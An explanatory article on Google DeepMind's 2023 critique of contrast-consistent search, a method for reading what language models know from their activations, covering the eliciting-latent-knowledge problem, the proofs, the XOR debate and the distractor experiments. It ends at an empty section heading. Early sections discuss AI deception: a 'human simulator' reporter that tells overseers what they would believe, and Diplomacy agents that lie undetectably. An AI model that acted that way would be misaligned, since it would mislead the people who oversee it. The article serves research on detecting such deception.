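# DeepMind's 2023 critique of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what language models know

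## The problem of finding what a model knows, and the method DeepMind examined

In December 2023 six researchers, five at Google DeepMind and one at Google Research, published a critique of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a large language model knows from the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS and similar methods find whichever property of the text is most prominent in those numbers, rather than knowledge. That property can be an irrelevant word at the end of the text or the opinion of a character the text mentions. By "knowledge" the researchers meant the real-world information that a model's weights encode. They took no position on whether language models believe anything, but wanted access to whatever in the weights makes a model's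 predictions repeatedly correct.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS a year before DeepMind's critique. The method quickly became popular with people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. A moderator of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, highlighted the DeepMind team's companion post there. The moderator remarked that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in aligning systems built with present-day techniques, and knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction. CCS appealed to people partly because of a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had set out in December 2021.

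### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so the system chooses the actions. It uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

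Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The footage looks the same in all these cases. But the predictor could hardly predict the footage correctly after tampering unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows in cases like this, including what its overseers cannot check.

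The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People have to supply the training answers, so the training can only use scenes that people fully understand. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes they don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted footage and predicts what a person watching it would conclude. Wherever people judge the scene correctly, both reporters give the same answer, so both get the same loss (the error score that training pushes down), and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the people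 who label the data make a mistake, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. When the footage fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers that it is safe, while the direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that works however training shapes the predictor's internals, so they dropped any proposal for which they could describe one plausible case of failure. This standard is called worst-case ELK. They adopted it because a strategy that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Average-case ELK requires only a method that works on the models people actually train, even if one can imagine a model on which it would fail. Burns and colleagues aimed at something like the average case. They treated the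 problem as an empirical one, on which experiments with existing models could make progress, so a counterexample alone does not settle whether their method is useful.

CCS rests on consistency, an idea that already appears in the 2021 report as a possible way to catch a human simulator. If two scenes have nearly the same actions and footage but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. A human simulator treats each scene separately, so if training compares its answers across many randomly chosen scenes and penalises mismatches, keeping its false answers consistent might take more computation than answering honestly.

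Christiano and colleagues did not think this would hold in the worst case. A bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can apply, which they called playing the "look consistent game". They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth on their own. They also thought cheating might stay easy as the predictor becomes more complicated, because the difficulty of looking consistent depends mostly on how people model the world, while direct translation might become harder. They called this argument far from watertight and left open the possibility that some consistency check could give honesty a large advantage.

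### Why researchers wanted a method without labels

The reporter's training labels are a problem because they record what people think is true, so a human simulator fits them perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argued that nobody has a list of what a language model knows, only a list of what people think they know. In a talk on the paper, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma (2024) added that labels are missing where the risk is highest, because as AI systems get stronger, it becomes easier to measure how well they do a task than to learn how they do it.

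An unsupervised method, one that learns without labelled answers, would get around this if it worked. It would also make present-day experiments more informative about future systems because, unlike a method that relies on human judgement, it would not have to change once questions became too hard for people to judge. The models themselves might still change at that point. Anthropic researchers were still studying such methods in 2026, under the name unsupervised elicitation.

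Burns and colleagues were also concerned about deception. They gave the example of AI agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, yet still represent internally whether they are lying. Reading their internal state might therefore reveal lies that asking them would not.

### How contrast-consistent search works

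CCS starts from a pile of yes-or-no questions without answers. Take "Are cats mammals?", an example that appears in both papers.

The first step is to write the question out once with each answer. This gives a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes", which the papers label $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", which they label $x^-$. One text is true and the other false, but the method has no information about which.

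Next, the experimenter runs each text through the language model and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. Burns and colleagues usually took them from the last layer, at the last token (the last word or piece of a word). Each text yields a long list of numbers, $\phi(x^+)$ or $\phi(x^-)$. CCS does not change the language model's weights.

The two lists differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, and the first may well be larger. So the third step, normalisation, averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts:

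$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

Both teams also rescaled the result, though Burns and colleagues found this less essential. The DeepMind team did it by dividing by the standard deviation. The result for "Are cats mammals? Yes" then represents how that text differs from a typical text ending in "Yes". The hope is that truth accounts for most of that difference. Varma later told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that in practice it is not at all clear that only truth is left.

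The fourth step trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the normalised activations and gives a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds everything up together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function: $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$. Since there are no right answers to train on, the weights come from minimising a loss that looks only at how the two outputs for each question relate:

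$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

averaged over all the questions. The consistency term rewards a probe whose two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence term rewards a probe that pushes at least one of the two outputs close to zero. Some possible outputs for the cat question show why CCS needs both:

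| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on the consistency term alone could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every text, and one trained on the confidence term alone could do so by outputting 0 for every text. With both terms, the probe scores well only if it outputs a value near 1 for one of the two texts and near 0 for the other. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

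To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$$

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give an average of 0.85, which is above 0.5 and so puts the cat question on the "Yes" side.

The last two rows of the table show that a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group's answer is "Yes" and which group's is "No". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, and the DeepMind team mostly did the same. This uses the labels, but only to choose between the two assignments.

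Burns and colleagues also sketched a way that could, in principle, make this choice without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "whales are fish" on opposite sides. Then one statement is true and the other false, so "cats are mammals and whales are fish" must be false, regardless of which one is true. The side where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the "false" side. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements.

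All of this makes a probe consistent and confident. To conclude that the probe has also found what the model knows, Burns and colleagues had to assume, as they openly stated, that few other features in a language model are likely to have the consistency properties of truth.

### What Burns and colleagues found

The results surprised many people, since it had not been obvious that a method without labels could do better than chance. Burns and colleagues tested six language models, small by current standards, on ten datasets that covered movie and product reviews, topic classification, reading comprehension, story completion and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question directly and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They strengthened this baseline by shifting its threshold so that half of the predictions fell on each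 side.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the strengthened baseline. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, whose training data had included nine of the ten datasets. Logistic regression, an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations but given the correct answers, reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the baseline.

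The four-point gain varied widely across models. CCS beat the baseline by almost 13 points on T5 but did about two points worse on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain over the other four models is a little under two points. Probes also carried over between tasks, which is perhaps better evidence that CCS had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when Burns and colleagues tested it on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same task.

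The experiment that most interested alignment researchers tried to mislead the models. The authors put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, saying for example that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly, even if it has the information to answer correctly. This seemed to work on the model UnifiedQA, where baseline accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

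This result is weaker than it sounds, because the absurd prefix had hardly any effect on the other models, and only UnifiedQA showed the contrast. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy by about three points and the baseline's by less than one. UnifiedQA's 83.8% came from activations in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, the part that produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as far as the baseline did. Burns and colleagues also reported that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one, so the baseline may have dropped because the prefix was strange text and not because the model was copying falsehoods. The experiment shows that CCS can stay accurate when a model's outputs get worse, but not that the model knows the answer and says something else.

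Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that actively lies, because they knew of no suitable setup, but they suggested lie detection as a good test for later work. The DeepMind team set out to do roughly that by building a deception detector, which would compare what CCS extracted from a model with what the model stated and treat a mismatch as a sign of dishonesty. Varma recalled that the team was at first "pretty optimistic". But such a detector needs a probe that tracks what the model knows. If the probe tracks something that merely correlates with the right answer on the test questions, a mismatch is no evidence of a lie. The team spent a long time trying to make CCS work well enough for this purpose before writing up why it didn't.

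## The proof that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features besides truth would share its consistency properties. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that weaken this assumption, at least as a claim about the CCS loss. Both proofs need only the definition of the loss and a few lines of algebra.

### Theorem 1: a perfect score for any feature

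Take any rule $h$ that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question. The rule could be "the right answer is yes", "the question has an even number of letters" or the result of a coin toss. According to Theorem 1, some probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and gives exactly the answers of $h$. The probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and the opposite for the "No" text:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

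Putting these outputs into the two terms of the loss gives

$$\text{consistency} = \left[h(q) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q))\right)\right]^2 = \left[h(q) - h(q)\right]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

Since $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0, so the confidence term is 0. The averaged prediction, $\tfrac{1}{2}[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))]$, equals $h(q)$, so the probe gives the same answers as the rule.

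Here is the theorem at work on four questions, with the rule "the question begins with 'Are'":

| Question | Right answer | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are whales fish? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe has zero loss and 50% accuracy. CCS doesn't specify which of its two groups means "Yes", but swapping them would leave the accuracy at 50%, because the probe would then be right about Paris and whales and wrong about cats and the Sun.

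There are sixteen ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. Only two are useful, the right answers and their exact opposite, which swapping every yes and no would correct. With a thousand questions there are $2^{1000}$ ways, and still only two are useful. A pattern like the one in the table could also go unnoticed in real data. In the companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave the example of questions that all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

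### Theorem 2: flipping a probe on chosen questions

The probe in Theorem 1 outputs exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid function can approach but never reach. Theorem 2 covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. It shows that for any probe $p$ and any set of yes-or-no answers $g$, there is another probe that gives the answers $g$ and has exactly the same loss as $p$.

To build it, leave the outputs alone on every question where the old probe already agrees with $g$, and replace each output $p$ with $1 - p$ on the others. The paper writes this with the symbol $\oplus$, which stands for exclusive or (XOR), a combination of two yes-or-no features that is true when exactly one of them is true. The authors extended it to numbers between 0 and 1:

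$$a \oplus b = (1 - a)\,b + (1 - b)\,a$$

$$p'(x) = p(x) \oplus \left[f_p(q) \oplus g(q)\right]$$

Here $f_p(q)$ is the old probe's answer to the question. The bracket equals 1 when that answer differs from $g$ and 0 when it matches. Since $p \oplus 1 = 1 - p$ and $p \oplus 0 = p$, the formula flips the old probe's outputs in the first case and leaves them unchanged in the second.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals? No", and we want it to answer "No". Flipping gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01, because the outputs used to add up to 0.1 too much and now add up to 0.1 too little. But the original confidence term changes:

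| | Consistency | Original confidence | Original loss | Symmetrised confidence | Symmetrised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After: 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The original term looks for an output near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. It gives the first probe no credit for its 0.9, so the loss falls by more than half when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", although the probe is no more confident than before. Farquhar and colleagues illustrated this bias with an example from the researcher Fabien Roger. If a probe has to output the same number for every text, the original loss is lowest at 0.4, and there is no good reason to prefer that to 0.6. They corrected the term so that it treats both ends alike:

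$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1 - p(x^+),\, 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

Flipping a probe only reorders the four numbers in the brackets, so the smallest one stays the same. Theorem 2 holds for this symmetrised loss, which the team also used in all its experiments.

Burns and colleagues already knew that flipping every answer at once leaves the loss unchanged. Theorem 2 extends this to flipping each answer separately, because every term in the loss concerns a single question. A probe can therefore be right about cats and wrong about whales without increasing the loss.

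### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that certain probes exist, in the sense that one can write down their outputs. CCS considers only linear probes, which are based on a weighted sum of the activations, and a linear probe may be unable to produce those outputs. Even if it can, training may find a different probe with an equally low loss. The paper acknowledges both limitations.

The theorems don't prove that CCS fails on real models. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from them that if CCS works, it must be because of inductive bias rather than the loss. Inductive bias is the tendency of a particular model, prompt and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. The researchers added, with a little less confidence, that inductive biases are hard to trust for a problem like ELK.

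They replied to the objection about linear probes that the burden of proof "really ought to go the other way", because nobody had shown that linear probes should be expected to find knowledge and not many other things as well. This seems a fair reply to the original argument for CCS, which was that truth has a special structure and the loss picks it out. But the reply doesn't help predict what CCS will find on a given dataset.

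*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) notes that researchers often train probes on fewer texts than there are numbers in each list of activations. Under those conditions, even a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers on its training questions, including random ones. A fit to random answers would not carry over to new questions, though. A probe can keep finding the wrong feature on new texts only if the model's activations encode that feature in a form the probe can read.

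### The objection from a word at the end of the text

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, raised an objection about the team's simplest experiment in the comments under the companion post. The team had added "Banana" to half of the movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half, and CCS often learned to sort the reviews by these words. In each contrast pair, one text called the review "positive" and the other called it "negative", but both ended in the same extra word.

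Marks pointed out that a probe that only detects "Banana" has a high loss. It outputs 1 for both texts of a banana pair and 0 for both texts of a shed pair. The two outputs should add up to 1 but instead add up to 2 or 0, so the consistency term is 1, its maximum. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a lower loss.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that CCS had learned something else: the XOR of the extra word and the appended answer.

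| End of the text | Ends in "Banana" | Answer is "negative" | XOR (the probe's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe outputs 1 for one member of each pair and 0 for the other, so the loss is zero. The averaged prediction is 1 for every banana review and 0 for every shed review. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with "ends in 'Banana'" as the rule.

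Marks doubted that such a probe could still work after normalisation, which is supposed to remove the trace of the appended answer. Shah replied that normalisation removes the answer word but leaves the XOR. In the table, half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana", so the XOR is 1 for half of them, and the same is true of the "negative" texts. The XOR therefore has the same average in both groups, and subtracting that average leaves the differences within each group unchanged.

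The probe that CCS is supposed to find also computes an XOR. A text is true if it calls a positive review "positive" or a negative review "negative", so truth is the XOR of "the review is positive" and "the answer is 'negative'". Replacing "the review is positive" with "the text ends in 'Banana'" gives the unwanted probe. Shah therefore saw no clear way for more normalisation to remove the unwanted probe without also removing the intended one.

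Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, later offered a partial solution. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and normalised each group separately. If a group contains only banana reviews, the XOR within it depends only on the appended answer, so normalisation removes it. The group still contains both positive and negative reviews, so the difference between true and false texts remains. With random words added to the reviews, this method raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained with the correct answers.

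Shah's difficulty returns if the texts are grouped by the wrong feature. A group of only positive reviews would lose the difference between true and false texts, for the same reason that a group of banana reviews loses the unwanted XOR. The method works when the distractor is more prominent than the review's sentiment, as it was in this experiment. Laurito and colleagues also said that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

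### Whether language models represent XORs

Shah's answer depended on an empirical claim about language models. The four combinations of two yes-or-no features can be drawn as the corners of a square, with one feature on each axis. The XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. A linear probe can therefore detect the XOR only if the activations also vary along a third direction that tracks it.

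Shah reported that the team had seen this in unpublished plots, and suggested why a model might do it. If a model has a direction for each of two features and a third for their XOR, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. Marks said it would be "shocking" if language models did this in general, though Shah had not claimed that they did it for all features. Shah called broader claims speculation, but thought it might be especially useful where a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, because whether the answer is true is the XOR of whether the statement is true and whether the answer is "No".

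Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong and published the results in January 2024. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so the statements varied in three features: whether they began with "Alice", whether they contained "not", and whether they were true. Marks then trained supervised linear probes on the activations at the final full stop and tested them on held-out statements.

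Marks found that the XORs were readable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and wrote that "Rohin was right and I was wrong". Even the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was readable, though Marks had chosen it because the model had no apparent use for it. It stayed readable after Marks subtracted the average activations of the negated and unnegated statements separately, a step that closely resembles normalisation in CCS and that made "not" itself unreadable. The result was the same for texts ending in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

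The readable XORs in this model came from training. An alternative explanation was that any large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that XORs become readable by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what it learned in training. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR was at most 75% accurate. A probe can reach 75% without detecting the XOR, by checking whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right result for three of the four combinations.

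In other networks, XORs can be readable by chance. A commenter who simulated small random networks found readable XORs only when the input repeated each feature many times. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed more generally, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, that linear probes can read almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random features.

For simple distractors, the tests mostly close the first gap in the theorems, because they show that a linear probe on a real language model can express the unwanted XOR. They don't show that a linear probe can express every arbitrary rule that Theorem 1 allows.

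### Why probes work at all

The result left Marks with a puzzle about linear probes in general. Suppose a researcher trains a supervised probe to recognise true statements, and none of the training statements is about geography. On those statements, "true" and the XOR of "true" and "about geography" always match, so if both are equally prominent, the probe will rely on both equally. On statements about geography the XOR reverses, the two signals cancel out, and accuracy should fall to 50%. Any feature that stays constant in the training data could cause the same failure. Yet linear probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of text, and in Marks's own tests a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked fine on the "Bob" ones.

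Marks also worried about the number of candidates. A model with $N$ features has about $N^2/2$ XORs of two features, but close to $2^N$ if XORs can combine any number of them. Anyone who hopes, as Burns and colleagues did, to list all the truth-like features in a model and pick out its knowledge might face an exponentially longer list.

Shah thought the solution to both problems was that basic features are more prominent than their XORs. If XORs arise as a side effect of other computation, they should be less prominent the more features they combine. If the model computes them because they are useful, it should still devote more of its capacity to the basic features, which are more useful. Either way, a model might represent many XORs of two features and hardly any of three or more.

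A supervised probe could then still work when the topic changes. Suppose "true" contributes 2 to the probe's total and the XOR contributes 1, giving 3 on the training data. On statements about geography, the XOR contributes −1, so the total falls to 1 and the probe is less confident but still correct. Marks's plots gave this some support. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation in the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

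CCS loses this protection because normalisation removes the more prominent basic feature, the appended answer, but leaves behind its XORs with other features. Shah guessed that without normalisation, CCS would have simply detected the answer word in nearly all of the team's experiments. Marks was not fully satisfied and still wanted to know why a model would represent so many XORs with no apparent use.

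Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a possible mechanism in a toy network with 1,000 neurons and 100 on-or-off inputs, of which usually three were on at a time. Newgas trained the network to report whether both inputs were on in each of the 4,950 possible pairs. In the solution it learned, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fell into four classes that responded differently. A weighted sum of these classes could give any yes-or-no function of the two inputs, including XOR, which the network had not been trained to compute.

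But reading an XOR took larger weights. In Newgas's worked example, the largest was about 13, compared with 4 for reading a single input. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, and under such a penalty the probe will tend to pick the basic feature. This would explain why probes still generalise even though XORs are readable. Newgas cautioned that the analysis relies on approximations without rigorous proof. It also covers a network with one layer of neurons, which is much simpler than LLaMA-2-13B.

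Whether CCS training finds an unwanted probe is a separate question, and Schouten and Bloem found that the answer depends heavily on the confidence term of the loss. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each half of the loss removed in turn. On movie reviews, average accuracy was 87% with the full loss, 81% with the confidence term alone, and 60% with the consistency term alone. Adjustments that blocked the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 everywhere did not make up the difference, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

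Their explanation is that a sigmoid only comes close to 0 or 1 when the weighted sum inside it is large. For weights of a given overall size, the sum is largest when the weights point along the directions in which the activations vary most. The confidence term therefore favours probes that pick up prominent features, and measurements of the trained probes' directions confirmed this. This helps the probe find truth when the two texts of a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, because truth is then often among the most prominent features. But if another feature is more prominent, the term favours that feature just as strongly.

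## The experiments: what the probes found instead of the answer

If CCS tends to find the most prominent feature, it should go wrong when that feature is irrelevant. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing the wording of the prompts and checking what the probes detected.

Their main model was Chinchilla-70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained only to predict text. They also used T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Most of the questions came from three datasets: movie reviews to label as positive or negative, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and short texts to sort by topic.

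The team compared CCS with two standard unsupervised methods, both of which start from the difference between the two lists of activations in each contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most and splits the questions by whether they fall above or below zero along it. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters. A probe with random weights served as the floor, and supervised logistic regression again served as the ceiling. The ceiling is probably too high, because the team tested logistic regression on its training data.

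Each method ran with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights. Within an experiment, only the prompt changed. The paper presents most results as plots, with few exact accuracies in the text.

### Random words at the end of the text

In the first experiment, the one Marks had questioned, the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. With the standard prompt, which lacked the extra word, all the unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by sentiment with high accuracy on Chinchilla. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. A substantial number of CCS probes also detected the extra word with 100% accuracy, through the XOR that Shah described, but others did not.

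Some probes seem to have found neither feature. Filan, reading values off the plot, thought most CCS probes scored about 50% on both the extra word and sentiment, and that some reached 85–90% on one or the other. Varma agreed that some probes matched neither. The team had looked at how such probes sorted the examples and could rarely explain it.

The effect also varied with the dataset and the model. On Chinchilla, the reading questions gave roughly the same pattern as the reviews, although accuracy was not high even with the standard prompt. On topic classification, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the extra word. Farquhar and colleagues explained this with a plot of the activations, in which the right answer lay along the direction of greatest variation and the extra word along the next one.

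T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on reviews and reading questions, but with lower accuracy. On topic classification, every unsupervised method was near chance with T5-11B. The extra words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, though some CCS probes still detected them.

The topic results fit the claim that these methods find the most prominent feature. They also show that the right answer can be the most prominent feature even when there is an obvious distractor. The claim is nearly true by definition for PCA, which returns the direction of greatest variation, but for CCS it is an empirical finding, and the probes that matched neither feature don't fit it well.

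The team acknowledged that nobody would add "Banana" to real data by accident. Varma told Filan that Chinchilla was a fairly weak model and that a nonsense word easily throws off its predictions of what comes next. He expected models trained to follow instructions to be harder to distract, and the team saw this with T5-FLAN-XXL. In 2026, researchers tested distractors that occur naturally.

### Why different starting weights gave different probes

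Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss, while the DeepMind team reported all 50 to see how robust the method was. The original procedure might therefore have discarded the bad probes.

When Filan asked about this, Varma thought the lower-loss probes in the banana and shed experiment had tracked the distractor, and said this fitted the plots, where the distractor separated the texts more cleanly than sentiment did. If so, keeping the lowest-loss probe would have made the result worse. But Varma was speaking from memory and gave no figures.

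Varma attributed the spread to local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. Training stops when it reaches one, so a probe that starts near the banana direction may end there.

An earlier analysis by Fabien Roger, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), shows how many solutions there are. Roger tested CCS without distractors on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the models Burns and colleagues used. On some easy datasets, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy. (A random probe can beat 50% because the evaluation uses the better of the two ways to label its groups.) Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new probe's direction to lie at right angles to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

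The DeepMind paper cites this as evidence that there is more than one knowledge-like classifier. Burns disagreed in a reply to Roger, arguing that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them, and the resulting probes will give nearly the same answers. Another of Roger's results supports Burns. When Roger removed the single direction connecting the average true text to the average false text, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Roger's probes may therefore be many versions of one classifier. This explanation does not cover the banana and shed probes, which sort the reviews differently from a sentiment probe.

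Burns also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy means making a fifth as many errors, so CCS can be much better than a random probe even on the easy datasets.

Roger found that different seeds led CCS to roughly the same direction on datasets where it worked well. Schouten and Bloem later found a pattern that may reconcile this with the spread in DeepMind's results. They trained CCS with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with almost no variation. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points when they took activations at the answer word. The results varied most on datasets where the two texts of a pair differed consistently in more than one way, as they do when "Banana" and "Shed" are added.

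One of their datasets, COPA, contained such a distractor naturally. It describes an event and asks which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on it, and its best probe reached about 68%. Schouten and Bloem developed an alternative to CCS that returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single probe. On COPA, the top direction tracked whether a choice described something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, when the event was a host serving dinner, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

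### When Alice states an opinion

To make the distractor more realistic, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with an opinion. They began the new prompt by introducing Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" followed by either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

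On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS results no longer split between seeds. The team found a similar pattern across all three models and datasets, and at every layer of Chinchilla it tested. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so the team used five mentions for its main results on that model, and even then the CCS probes varied more.

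These probes failed to find the sentiment, and they may not have found an opinion either. The team acknowledged in a footnote that a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the answer that agrees with her is "positive", so in every text an answer agrees with Alice exactly when it repeats the earlier word. The experiment therefore can't show that CCS picks up a character's beliefs. If the probes were only matching words, it is another version of the banana and shed experiment with more natural text.

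CCS might instead track whatever the model computes to predict the next word. Varma raised this possibility with Filan, noting that the prompts deliberately nudge the model to continue in Alice's voice. If everyone copies Alice, her answer is the expected one, and a probe that distinguishes expected from unexpected answers would agree with her. This would still count against CCS, which is supposed to recover the truth when a model's outputs are misleading.

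Roger had found some evidence for such an effect in GPT-J. Adding a phrase like "That's right!" after the answer sometimes lowered the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, but CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier. Roger's tentative explanation was that the last layer keeps mainly the information used to predict the next word. The DeepMind team took activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, where this should matter less, though a model may begin computing its next word well before the last layer.

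A commenter on the companion post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that a model like Chinchilla has no knowledge of its own, because it has only learned to imitate human text. But Chinchilla does represent the sentiment of a review, since the same methods found it with the standard prompt, and that is enough to count as knowledge under the team's definition.

### When the probe has to infer Alice's answer

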